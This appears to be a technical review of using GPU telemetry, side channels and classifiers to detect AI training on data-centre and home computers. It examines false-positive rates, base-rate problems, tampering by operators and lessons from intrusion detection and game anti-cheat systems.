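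A verifier could also measure voltage at a USB or HDMI port. These ports share a power supply with the GPU, so their voltage changes slightly when the GPU's load changes. Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, built a small device that records these changes at up to 350,000 samples a second. They used the recordings to identify which family of neural network the GPU was running, or which of several video clips it was showing. They present the device mainly as a spying tool that a cleaner could plug in without knowing a password, but suggest that owners could use it to detect malicious software. A verifier could send such a device to people's homes, but the owner could easily unplug it.

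### Timed puzzles

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the verifier can trust neither the computer nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If other work is competing for the GPU, the answer arrives late.

They tried four kinds of puzzle, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the chip:

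- a search for an input that gives a particular kind of result when scrambled, which many of the chip's units can share and which also uses a lot of memory;
- a long chain of calculations in which every step needs the result of the previous one;
- multiplications of very large matrices, which occupy the tensor cores;
- a calculation on a large block of random data that the operator has promised to keep in the GPU's memory.

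The first three slowed down when a language model was running on the same GPU. On a T4, an older data-centre card, the search took longer alongside a model that used 2 gigabytes of memory, and longer still alongside one that used 9. Search times vary a lot by chance, so the verifier needs many answers to notice a change. The time taken by the chain of calculations is much more predictable.

The memory puzzle gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues stored a 60-gigabyte block on an H100. When the block had moved to the computer's main memory, the answer came more than 350 milliseconds later than when it stayed on the H100, and the two cases were easy to tell apart in 550 tests. A language model with 72 billion weights was large enough to push part of the block out, which caused a detectable delay.

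The first three puzzles have to run continuously, which uses power and slows down the legitimate work. The memory puzzle runs only at random moments and hardly affects speed, but its block takes up three quarters of the memory on a standard 80-gigabyte H100. Reserving the same share of a 24-gigabyte gaming card would leave 6 gigabytes, too little for many new games.

The larger problem is that a busy chip isn't necessarily training. The only other work Monfared and colleagues ran beside the puzzles was inference, and a game or simulation would presumably delay the answers too. They also give no detection or false-positive rates, because they left the choice of a threshold to later research. The puzzles are better suited to confirming that a chip is idle, such as one an operator has declared switched off under an agreement. The memory puzzle could also limit training directly. With 20 gigabytes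 free and 16 bytes per weight, a chip can train at most about 1.25 billion weights by ordinary methods, but it also couldn't run large models for customers.

### What leaks on a home computer

Security researchers have studied much the same question from the attacker's side, looking at what one program can detect about another on the same computer by monitoring the GPU. Their results show what a home monitor could detect and what other information it would reveal.

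When two programs share a GPU, they normally take turns of up to about 2 milliseconds each, so either program can estimate how long the other ran by measuring its own wait. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues collected these waiting times on three gaming cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090, and trained a classifier on them. Their program, which needed no special permissions, identified which of 200 popular websites the user was opening in Chrome with 92.84% accuracy. It also recognised which of 20 image networks the card was training, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications) of 94.4%.

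With other programs running in the background, the score for recognising networks fell to 73.74% on average and to 50.16% in the worst case. A home computer often has several programs open, so these lower figures may be closer to everyday conditions. The attack also doesn't work from JavaScript on a web page, so the user would have to install software.

Motta's master's thesis, *TEXAS*, reports similar results on newer cards, the RTX 3050, 4070 and 5070. A program without special permissions measured delays in two parts of the chip and classified the other work running on it as one of four kinds of neural network or as cryptocurrency mining, with F1 scores above 0.90. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.63, for networks with similar designs, to 0.96. The classifier needed new examples from each type of card.

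A verifier could in principle distribute such a monitor as an ordinary app, but both classifiers chose from a fixed list of possibilities, which is much easier than deciding whether an unknown program is training. Kim and colleagues' program also uses GPU time, so running it all day would slow down the owner's games.

The website result shows that telemetry can reveal private information even though it gives no direct access to a network's weights or training data, which is why Rahman and Tajdari call it privacy-preserving. Even one power reading a second would show when somebody is at home and how long they play games. Arefin and Serwadda cite earlier attacks that used a GPU's built-in power readings to work out the design of a neural network. Faster measurements can expose even the network's weights, which might be a company's most valuable secret. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered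 weights from physical signals.

None of these studies identified websites from readings taken once a second; Kim and colleagues relied on differences of a fraction of a millisecond. A verifier can therefore partly protect users by sampling no faster than necessary. Analysing the readings on the user's own computer and sending the verifier only the alarms would protect users better, but the verifier would then have to trust software running on a machine the user controls.

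### Who could falsify the readings

How much this matters depends on who controls the computer. When a customer rents a cloud GPU, the provider runs the underlying system and can read the telemetry without the customer's help. A company that owns its data centre, or a person with a gaming computer, controls all of the software. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Improving the classifier would not help, because the false readings could match those from ordinary work.

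Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the readings are genuine. They say future chips would need to let the monitor read the sensors by a route the operator can't alter, sign the readings so that replayed ones can be detected, and confirm that nobody has modified the monitoring software. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 has no tamper-proof record of its own use, and researchers have broken the protected mode that NVIDIA offers for confidential work.

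Signing the readings wouldn't guarantee that they are accurate on a card that its owner can open. Yang and colleagues mention that extreme overclockers already tamper with the resistors that the power sensor relies on, so that the card draws more power than its limit allows. The chip could correctly sign a wrong reading from such a sensor.

An external probe belongs to the verifier, so its readings don't depend on software that could misreport them, but it requires physical security. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site. Both conditions are plausible in a data centre, where the most important training takes place and thousands of GPUs are housed in one guarded building.

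Fitting probes to GPUs in homes is hardly plausible. NVIDIA shipped more than five million desktop GPUs in one quarter of 2023, according to Yang and colleagues. If each installer could fit ten probes a day, 250 days a year, keeping up with new cards at that rate would take about 8,000 installers. Owners could still remove the probe or move the card to another computer afterwards.

For personal devices, that leaves built-in telemetry, perhaps with a smart plug as a rough check. Telemetry would work on people who have no reason to interfere with it. Protected sensors could eventually make the readings harder to falsify, but only on new graphics cards, and people keep their old ones for a long time. In 2023, designs launched between 2016 and 2018 still made up nearly half of the GPUs in desktop computers.

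## Building a classifier and testing it on undisguised work

A verifier needs a classifier to turn readings from a chip into a decision. The classifier's performance depends at least as much on the choice of labelled recordings as on the learning method.

### An early benchmark

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings from a university computing cluster and invited others to classify them. They wanted to help operators run such clusters efficiently, not to enforce rules on AI. Their labelled data came from 3,430 jobs, each training one of 26 kinds of neural network on NVIDIA V100 GPUs. A classifier had to identify the kind of network from 60 seconds of seven readings, including power, temperature and memory use.

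The best result, 93.02%, came from a random forest, a method that averages the answers of many simple decision trees. Tang and colleagues first reduced the 3,780 numbers in each recording to 28, which describe how much each reading varied and how closely each pair of readings varied together. Neural networks that processed the full recordings in order did slightly worse, at 92.09%. Both 2026 studies of training detection also chose random forests that use summary numbers.

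The 93.02% was for recordings from the middle of a job. On recordings of the first 60 seconds, the best forest reached only 83.17%, probably because programs begin by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whatever network comes next. A monitor that checked only the start of each job would have the same difficulty.

All the labelled jobs in the challenge were AI training, so it did not test whether a classifier could tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless cite it as evidence that AI work can be distinguished from other computing.

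### From recordings to features

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, totaling about 117 hours of GPU time. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. The researchers started every program themselves, so they knew the correct labels.

They then cut the recordings into windows. In their main test, each window lasted 30 seconds and a new one started every 15, so neighbouring windows shared half their readings. This produced 26,496 windows, each with 30 readings of nine signals, or 270 numbers.

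A classifier would have trouble learning from these numbers directly, because the same pattern can begin at any point in a window. Rahman and Tajdari therefore calculate 166 features, which are numbers that summarise the window:

- 117 describe the nine signals one at a time, with 13 statistics for each, such as its average, its maximum and how much it varies.
- 15 are autocorrelations, which measure whether utilization, power and memory use repeat themselves after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds.
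- The other 34 include the ratio of power to utilization and the share of time the chip is idle.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a signal and the same signal a few seconds later. If a training run updates its weights every five seconds, its power draw will roughly repeat every five seconds, so the autocorrelation will be high at delays of 5, 10 and 20 seconds and lower at a delay of 2 seconds.

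### One window through two forests

The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use contains two random forests. The AI forest classifies work as AI or non-AI, and the training forest classifies AI work as training or inference.

Suppose the window comes from somebody fine-tuning a language model on an RTX 5090. The AI forest receives all 166 features. Each of its 400 trees applies a series of yes-or-no tests, for example whether memory use peaked above 12 gigabytes and then whether average power exceeded 300 watts. The tests place the window in a small group of similar windows from the labelled recordings, and the tree outputs the share of that group that was AI work. Each tree was trained on a different random sample of windows, with only about a dozen random features available for each test, so the trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when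 the forest averages their outputs. If the average is 0.96, the window goes on to the training forest.

The forest that detects training learned only from AI work. It doesn't receive the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so it relies on the shape and rhythm of the signals. One feature it can use is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. A card that alternates evenly between 300 and 400 watts has a coefficient of about 0.14, and so does a larger card that alternates evenly between 600 and 800. Leaving out the levels keeps the forest from memorising how much power a particular chip uses for a particular model. If the forest gives a window of measurements a 0.81 probability of being training, the monitor reports training as long as its threshold is below 0.81.

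Rahman and Tajdari considered a single classifier that labels each workload as training, inference or other, but saw that it could mislabel AI work. If an AI workload could be either training or inference, the classifier might assign probabilities of 0.33 to training, 0.32 to inference and 0.35 to other work. It would then label the workload "other", even though the combined probability of AI work is 0.65. Classifying the workload as AI or non-AI first avoids this error.

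However, the two-stage design has its own weakness. If the AI forest misclassifies a game as AI work, the training forest must label it as training or inference, although it was trained only on examples of AI work. The label will then depend on whether the game's rhythm happens to be closer to that of training or inference.

### What the 98% measures

A fair test of a classifier uses recordings that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari divided their runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all windows from one run in the same group. Neighbouring windows share half their readings, so splitting a run between groups could have put the same readings in both the training and test data.

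The classifier labeled 98.21% of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.90% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Three other learning methods were less accurate on the same features, ranging from slightly below the forest to 89.81% for logistic regression, which adds up the features with a weight for each. The forest's advantage over logistic regression suggests that combinations of features matter, such as steady power together with rising memory use.

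Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a "non-adversarial" baseline, meaning one without disguised training, but their own counts contradict this. The figures cover 1,396 runs, but 421 of the 1,404 runs were disguised training, leaving only 983 undisguised. So at least 413 of the runs behind the baseline must have been disguised. In their abstract, they describe the 98.2% as accuracy "across the whole corpus", which fits the counts better.

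So the 98.90% is a detection rate for a mixture of ordinary and disguised training, and the rate for ordinary training alone is probably higher. The 3.06% false-alarm rate might also be lower for a classifier fitted only to ordinary training. None of the inference or other work was disguised, but this classifier had learned from training that imitates such work, which may have made it more likely to mistake that work for training.

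When the classifier was trained on data from all nine GPU models, it made no mistakes on new runs of undisguised work. This test was easier than it sounds, because the researchers ran most programs several times, so a "new" run was often of a program already in the training data. When they instead held out every run of one undisguised workload at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

That average could hide large errors. The collection has about 90 undisguised workloads, so a classifier that was always wrong about two of them and always right about the rest would score almost 98%. But it would misclassify anyone running either of those two workloads every time.

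Window length made little difference to accuracy, which was still 98.15% with windows of only five seconds. Five readings are too few to calculate an autocorrelation at 5, 10 or 20 seconds, so the classifier must have relied heavily on something other than slow cycles, probably levels of power and memory use. It could use those levels because the comparison of learning methods seems to have used a single forest with all 166 features, not the two-stage version. But levels differ greatly between chips, so a classifier that depends on them may fail on unfamiliar hardware.

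### Unfamiliar chips

Rahman and Tajdari tested this in two ways. In the first, they held out each of nine GPU models in turn, fitted the classifier to the other eight, and tried it on the one held out. It was 100% accurate on eight of the models and 99.8% accurate on the B200, a recent data-centre chip (the text of the study gives 99.4%). These scores exceed the 98.21% for familiar chips, which suggests that this test left out the disguised runs.

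In the second test, the researchers fitted the classifier to one GPU model and tried it on another. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both were data-centre chips, but often fell below 50% when the classifier was fitted to a consumer card and tried on a data-centre chip.

| What was new to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another undisguised run, on a familiar GPU model | 100% |
| An undisguised workload | 97.6% on average |
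| A GPU model, after learning from the other eight | 99.8 to 100% |
| A data-centre GPU, after learning from one other data-centre GPU | Above 90% |
| A data-centre GPU, after learning from one consumer GPU | Often below 50% |

Differences in scale probably explain much of the failure. The RTX 4050 laptop card has 6 gigabytes of memory, while an H200 has 141. On the laptop, memory use above 5 gigabytes might be a reasonable sign of training, but on an H200 even a small language model answering questions can use more than that. A classifier trained on cards of many sizes is more likely to learn patterns that hold on all of them.

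Rahman and Tajdari consider the single-card results irrelevant to governance because a regulator could collect data from many GPU models. That argument is fair for data centres, which mostly use a limited number of designs, but weaker for personal devices. Accuracy also dropped when moving between consumer cards and from data-centre chips to consumer cards. The study includes only three consumer models (the RTX 4050, 5080 and 5090), and the researchers rented the 5090 in the cloud, so only a laptop and a desktop represent people's own computers. They tested no GPU released before 2020, which leaves out older cards still common in desktop computers.

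The test on a ninth GPU model also seems to have changed only the chip. The other eight had usually run the same programs, so the classifier could recognise familiar work on unfamiliar hardware. On the laptop, a classifier trained only on other runs from that laptop scored 95.14%, while one trained only on the eight other GPU models scored 100%. Training on more workloads evidently helped more than training on the right chip. A monitor on a home computer would often encounter a new program on a new card, and neither test covers that case.

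### Unfamiliar models

Gargiulo and Kulp used one H200 throughout and varied the language model instead. They recorded the GPU's supply current while it ran 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion weights. For each model, they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads ten times each, for a total of 930 five-second traces.

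To make the comparison between training and inference fair, the researchers used the same batch size and text length in both cases for most recordings, so the classifier couldn't succeed merely by detecting larger batches in training. Its 30 features also ignore the absolute strength of the signal. Twenty-two describe how the signal's power is spread across fast and slow fluctuations, and the other eight describe how the signal behaves over time, such as how regularly it repeats and how often the chip goes quiet.

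The classifier again separates AI from non-AI work first, and then training from inference. On models absent from its training data, it correctly labeled 97% of traces as training, inference or non-AI. Labeling every trace as training would have been 54.8% accurate, because 510 of the 930 traces were training. The average F1 score, which weights the three classes equally, was 0.955. This is a little below the accuracy, so the classifier probably did slightly worse on inference or non-AI work than on training.

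*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, also supports transfer between language models. It reports how far other workloads departed from a model fitted only to power readings from Llama training. Training of Qwen, a different family of language models, was close to the Llama recordings, and inference was further away. But training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, was also further away, and BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary.

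A classifier built from examples of one language model's training therefore seems to recognize another language model's training well, but an image network's poorly. To detect all training, a verifier needs examples of many kinds. Rahman and Tajdari included image networks, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only language models.

The seventeen models also ran under the same conditions. Every workload ran in a continuous loop, and Gargiulo and Kulp chose settings so that each five-second training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update. In an ordinary run with longer steps, some five-second windows would contain no update, and the study doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise those windows as training.

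### The same method on new recordings

In November 2026, Kimpson published a more demanding test, refitting two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the traces they had made public. Kimpson trained the ordinary version on only the 930 undisguised traces, and the hardened version on those plus 680 traces of disguised training. Kimpson then tested both on separate recordings of an H200 running a much smaller language model, with 168 million weights.

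Both versions flagged all the ordinary training and none of the decode. On prefill, the ordinary version flagged 2.4% of windows as training. The hardened version flagged 100%, so a company that used it would have reported all its chatbot's prompt processing as training.

This is surprising because the inference traces used to fit both versions were all prefill-style work, with no decode, yet both versions classified decode correctly. One possible explanation is that disguised training looks a lot like inference, so fitting the hardened version to catch it made that version misclassify some real inference as training. This can't be the only cause, because the same thing happened without disguised training. Kimpson made 300 new traces following the original design, and a classifier fitted to these also flagged all the prefill, though with a different alarm threshold.

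Adding Kimpson's own prefill recordings to the training data helped, and the resulting classifier flagged only 4% of those windows as training. Because it had already seen them, the 4% is not a fair estimate for new windows. It does suggest that the features can separate this prefill from training once the classifier has examples of it.

The test was limited to one prefill recording of 170 windows, so 2.4% is only four windows. The refitted classifier also reached only 90.8% accuracy on the original traces, compared with the published 97%, partly because Kimpson used fewer features and a lower sampling rate. The original classifier might have handled the new prefill differently. Even so, the two refitted versions gave the same answers on ordinary training and decode, so a verifier who tested only those workloads would not have seen the disagreement.

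An overall error rate could also have hidden the hardened version's failure on prefill. Kimpson required each version to flag at least 80% of training and no more than 20% of decode and prefill combined. The hardened version met the second condition, at 16.7%, only because the test had five times as many decode windows (850) as prefill windows (170). With equal numbers, the rate would have been 50% and the classifier would have failed. False-positive rates are therefore more informative when researchers report them separately for each kind of work. The 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari report could likewise hide a workload that their classifier usually gets wrong.

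### What the recordings leave out

Neither of the two large collections closely resembles what a typical home computer does.

| Kind of work | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Language and image models, up to 70 billion weights | Fine-tuning of language models, up to 21 billion weights |
| Language-model inference | 264 runs | Prefill only |
| Other inference | 88 runs, including speech recognition and image generation | None |
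| Scientific computing | 65 runs, including a simulation of many moving bodies | Single operations, such as a Fourier transform |
| Rendering and video | 36 runs | None |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 runs | None |
| Games | None named | None |

The non-AI work in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection consists of an idle GPU and 24 short operations, such as sorting numbers, copying memory or multiplying matrices, each repeated in a loop. A real simulation or game combines many such operations and switches between them. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would recognise a complete program as non-AI work.

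Rahman and Tajdari used more realistic programs, including the 3D-graphics program Blender and the video converter FFmpeg. They name no games, but they describe 14 runs only as miscellaneous, and these could include games. Rendering in Blender is an imperfect substitute for a game because Blender works through a scene as fast as the chip allows, while a game responds to its player, pauses in menus and often limits its frame rate. The monitor takes one reading a second, so it can't detect individual frames, only slower changes such as a busy fight or a loading screen.

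Games that contain neural networks are even harder to classify. If the AI forest labeled a game with DLSS as AI work, it would be partly correct, and the training forest would then have to classify a mixture of rendering and inference that was not in its training data.

The small number of programs is a further problem. Rahman and Tajdari's 185 non-AI runs come from only 16 workloads by one of their counts and 19 by another, and 34 of the runs are of idle chips. If the classifier had labelled all 16 correctly, and they were a random sample of the programs people use, the result would rule out only error rates above about 17%, at 95% confidence. A classifier that is wrong about 17% of all programs would still have about a 5% chance of labelling all 16 correctly, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. Running the same 16 programs more times would not improve this bound.

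Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test some common data-centre work, including inference for many simultaneous users, large-scale data processing and predictive analytics. Their largest machines had eight GPUs, while the biggest training runs use many thousands. They expect training on large clusters to remain recognisable because the chips must exchange so much data, but they haven't tested this.

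For data centres, an operator or cloud provider could fill many of these gaps by recording the work its customers run. For home computers, the most useful addition would be several hundred hours of play from many games, on graphics cards of different ages and with the neural features both on and off. Researchers would then need to test the classifier on games and card models that were both left out of its training data, since a home monitor would routinely encounter new games on unfamiliar cards.

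## Setting the alarm threshold for millions of devices

A random forest gives each window a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags windows that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more training but also flags more work that isn't training. A monitor that flagged every window would catch all training but have a false-positive rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Antivirus software has the same problem. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) calls a high malware-detection score "effortless" for a product with lax rules.

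Rahman and Tajdari point out that a verifier can move the threshold without retraining the classifier. They suggest a low threshold for a regulator looking for covert training and a higher one for a cloud provider, which would not want to flag legitimate customers.

They also describe the score as a calibrated probability, so about 80% of windows that score 0.8 should be training. This holds only for the mix of work the forest learned from, which they weighted so that training counted as much as all other work combined. In that mix, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the window is training. If only one window in 10,000 contains forbidden training, the same score means odds of 4 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.04%.

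At that base rate, a score would have to be at least about 0.9999 for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. The forest averages the scores from its 400 trees, so a window would fall short even if 399 trees gave it a 1 and the last gave it 0.95. A threshold that strict would probably miss a lot of training.

### From one computer to a million

Suppose somebody uses a gaming computer for three hours a day, which makes 360 windows of 30 seconds. At the 3.06% false-positive rate from Rahman and Tajdari's main test, the monitor would raise about 11 false flags on that computer every day. If one window in 10,000 contains forbidden training and the monitor catches 98.9% of those windows, then:

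share of flags that are correct = (0.0001 × 0.989) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.989 + 0.9999 × 0.0306) ≈ 0.3%

Only about one flag in 310 would be correct. Catching every training window would barely improve that ratio, because nearly all the flags come from the other 9,999 windows. One in 10,000 is also a high base rate for home computers, equivalent to 100 in every million doing nothing but forbidden training. The calculation leaves out harmless training, such as a hobbyist's LoRA run, which would add more unwanted flags.

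The table shows what lower false-positive rates would achieve, on the generous assumption that the detection rate stays at 98.9%.

| False-positive rate | False flags per device | False flags per million devices, per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 11 a day | 11 million | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | One every 3 days | 360,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | One every 4 weeks | 36,000 | 50% |
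| 0.00076% (7.6 in a million) | One a year | 2,700 | 93% |

An owner might tolerate one false alarm a year, but that would require a false-positive rate about 4,000 times lower than 3.06%. Even at that rate, only about 12% of alarms would be correct if one computer in a million trained AI all day.

A monitoring system could have to cover far more than a million devices. NVIDIA shipped more than five million desktop GPUs in one quarter of 2023. If each went into a computer used for three hours a day, a monitor with a 3.06% false-positive rate would raise about 55 million false flags daily.

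The same monitor could still be useful at a few inspected sites. If inspectors recorded an hour of permitted work on each of 20 chips, they would collect 2,400 windows, and the monitor would falsely flag about 73 of them. Most of these false flags would probably come from a handful of programs, which the inspectors could ask the operator to run again while they watched. Inspectors choose sites they have reason to suspect, so prohibited work is likely to be more common there.

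Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a network of a few dozen computers that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught 70% of the intruders' entries and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the rest, 58% of its alarms would be correct. Several real detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than one in 100,000. Axelsson cites research on power station and paper mill operators to argue that most operators would stop trusting a detector well before half its alarms were false.

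### Waiting for more flags

The simplest remedy is to wait for several flags before raising an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations-research paper, analyses "waiting-time policies" of this general kind. It argues that acting on every signal is too costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Waiting would work very well if errors in different windows were independent. The chance of four false flags in a row would then be 0.0306⁴, or about 0.9 in a million. A monitor that required four flags in a row would raise a false alarm on each computer about once every nine years, and would still catch nearly all training that lasted more than a few minutes.

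Counting flags over a day would also work. A computer that did no training would average 11 false flags a day, and only about one such computer in a million would reach 30. Someone who trained a model for 15 minutes would reach 30 from the training alone. On these assumptions, a classifier with a 3.06% error rate would be accurate enough for use in millions of homes.

### Errors that repeat

Unfortunately, the errors are not independent. A game that resembles training will resemble it in the next window too, and again tomorrow.

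The 3.06% average could come entirely from programs that the classifier always gets wrong. Someone who played a game that is always misclassified for two hours would collect 240 flags in a row, so requiring four flags, or even 30, would not help them. If everyone had one favourite program, about 30,600 owners in every million would get alarms every day and the rest would never get one.

Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that real errors at least partly repeat in this way. Their classifier was 98.15% accurate with 5-second windows and 98.2% to 99.0% accurate with windows of 15 to 120 seconds. A 120-second window contains 24 times as many readings as a 5-second one. If errors in the short windows were independent, a majority vote among 24 of them would almost never be wrong, yet about 1% of decisions were wrong even at the best window length. This may be partly because longer windows gave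 the classifier fewer examples to learn from.

Kimpson's experiment with a current probe gives more direct evidence. The classifier wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of windows while a GPU was generating chatbot text, and the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were flagged. If the errors had been independent, the monitor would have been expected to raise about 0.03 alarms in the 28.5 minutes of this work, but it raised three. The errors clustered partly because the windows overlapped. But the classifier had been trained on the same kind of work on the same GPU, so a home monitor would probably do worse.

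Repeated errors can also come from one point in a program's run, such as its start. Kimpson's model of permitted work flagged only 5 of 850 windows of text generation, but those 5 were the first windows of all five runs. The error rate was therefore 0.6% per window but 100% per start. People at home open programs many times a day, so a monitor with this fault would raise flags far more often than you would expect from its average rate.

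### Proving that a rate is low enough

If a monitor's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent windows is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7.6 in a million, a tester therefore needs about 394,000 independent windows with no errors. One person would take three years to produce that many at three hours of use a day, and it is more than 25 times as many as Rahman and Tajdari's whole collection would yield if its windows did not overlap. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 624,000 windows.

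The need for independent samples makes the task much harder. A hundred hours of one game provide 12,000 windows but only one test of whether the classifier misreads that game. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 537 runs that involved no training. Even if all 537 were independent and the classifier had made no mistakes, the result would rule out only false-positive rates above 0.56%, or two false flags per device per day. To show that the classifier consistently misreads fewer than one program in 1,000, a tester would need to try about 3,000 randomly chosen programs and find none that it misreads.

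A short test of a monitor cannot rule out frequent false alarms. Kimpson's model of permitted work raised no alarms in the 28.5 minutes of text generation on the test day, but at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour.

Axelsson noticed a related weakness in a large American evaluation of intrusion detectors. The organisers had tested the detectors with new attacks but, in Axelsson's view, probably with much the same innocent traffic as before. The detectors caught a much smaller share of the new attacks, while false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that new kinds of innocent traffic would have caused more false alarms. Tests of training monitors should therefore vary the games at least as much as the training.

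A verifier could collect suitable data by running the monitor silently on volunteers' computers during a trial. One day of use by 1,100 volunteers would provide enough windows, with far more variety than three years on one computer. The verifier would also learn which programs cause repeated flags, although it would have to ask some volunteers what they had been running.

### A second sensor

If two sensors each had a 3.06% false-positive rate and made independent errors, both would flag the same non-training window about 0.09% of the time. That would still leave around 120 false flags per device per year. Requiring both to agree would lower the detection rate from 98.9% to 97.8%.

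In practice, the two sensors' errors would overlap. The obvious second sensor for a home computer is a smart plug, but in Rahman and Tajdari's tests on undisguised work, the GPU's power reading accounted for about 80% of the variation in power at the wall. A game whose power use rises and falls like that of training would therefore show much the same pattern on both sensors. The plug is useful against forged readings, but it would do little to prevent a game from being mistaken for training. That would require a different kind of evidence, such as which program is running.

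### Human review

People could also check each alarm before anyone acts on it. Game companies already do this when their software flags a player for possible cheating. They are the closest available comparison because they monitor millions of personal computers.

*XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) describes a system that checks players' aim for signs of cheating. Four former reviewers each judged six cases from *Counter-Strike 2*, half with the system's explanations. They took 2 minutes 43 seconds per case on average, with a range of 14 seconds to almost 8 minutes. At that average speed, checking the 11 million daily flags from a million computers would take about 62,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. If each computer raised one false alarm per year, checking them would take about 16 reviewers.

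Reviewers also make mistakes. Two of the six cases were skilled, honest players the system had wrongly flagged, and one of the eight judgments on them was wrong. These reviewers could watch a replay of the match, but someone reviewing a training alarm would have only graphs of power and memory use, which might look like training to a person for the same reason they did to the classifier. Settling the matter could require inspecting the owner's files, which would remove much of the privacy that telemetry is supposed to protect.

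According to Chavez's *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Riot Games sometimes tells players whose behaviour is suspicious but inconclusive to switch on extra Windows security features instead of banning them. A verifier could respond to weak evidence in a similarly mild way, by requesting more detailed readings for a week. This would be reasonable for a few thousand computers, but with 11 flags a day on an average device, almost every device would qualify for the request.

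### Error rates in game anti-cheat

Published figures from anti-cheat systems vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 5.9%, ranging from 4.1% to 10.1%. But in every row of their results, this figure equals one minus the precision, the share of verdicts of a given kind that are correct. It therefore seems to be an average error among the system's verdicts, for cheaters and honest players together, rather than the share of honest players it flagged. Accuracy averaged 88.4%, so nearly 12% of all verdicts were wrong.

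Riot's Vanguard, which runs on the player's own computer, appears far more reliable. Its developer Phillip Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev*, reports more than 175,000 cheating bans in *League of Legends*. Riot reversed fewer than one in 10,000 of them as real false positives, which would be fewer than 18 accounts. Because this rate is a share of bans, it should be compared with the 99.7% of the training monitor's flags that would be wrong, not with the 3.06%. It also counts only the mistakes that Riot acknowledged.

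The most likely reason for the gap is that Vanguard mainly looks for specific cheating software. Koskinas's *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* separates out bans based on a machine-learning assessment of behaviour, which are often used for players who cheat blatantly. A training monitor that used only power and memory readings would resemble this behavioural system, but could not be limited to blatant cases. Cheating is also fairly common, affecting just under 1% of ranked *VALORANT* games according to Koskinas, with a brief peak of 10% in Brazil. Each game has ten players, and an affected game usually has one cheater, so a rate of 1% of games means about one player in 1,000 is cheating, ten times the base rate in the example above.

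An alarm can also correctly identify a computer whose owner is not responsible for the training. Chavez reports that Riot had banned 3.6 million *VALORANT* accounts for cheating in four years and eventually reversed 4% of such bans because somebody had taken over the account. That implies about 144,000 reversals. Owners of monitored computers could be wrongly accused in the same way if a relative, a lodger or malicious software used their graphics card for training.

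### A list of known programs

False flags that recur whenever a particular program runs burden its users, but they are easier to fix than random ones. Once a verifier finds in a laboratory that a popular game causes false flags, it can dismiss them for every player. AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus software, similarly counts several false alarms from one application as one. It also warns that a rule that wrongly flags a few rare files can later cause a major false alarm if the vendor doesn't correct it. A verifier should therefore retrain the classifier on the game as well as listing it as a known cause of false flags. Riot made such a correction when it brought Vanguard to *League of Legends*, adjusting several rules because players often had other games open at the same time.

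The monitor would have to identify the running program, which it cannot do from the telemetry. Software on the computer could compare the program's files with those on the list, but the verifier would then learn which games people play and would have to trust software on a machine the owner controls. Checking only the program's name would not work, because anyone can rename a program.

The list would also never be complete, because developers constantly release new games and updates, and players modify old ones. Kimpson argues that anomalies are hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended, citing a 2010 paper by Sommer and Paxson on network intrusion detection. An agreement can avoid this problem in data centres by requiring operators to declare all their work, but this is impractical for home computers.

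Finally, forbidden training could run alongside a listed game. A verifier could reduce this risk by exempting only the game's normal pattern of readings. That would require recordings of each game on many graphics cards and at many settings, which is feasible for the few hundred most popular games but not for every game.

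## Testing the monitor against disguised training

The error rates given so far mostly concern people with no reason to deceive the monitor, but someone breaking a rule on training may accept a slower run to avoid an alarm. Disguised training is training altered so that its signature resembles that of other work. A disguise can change the level or timing of the readings, the pattern of memory use, or the share of time the chip spends on training.

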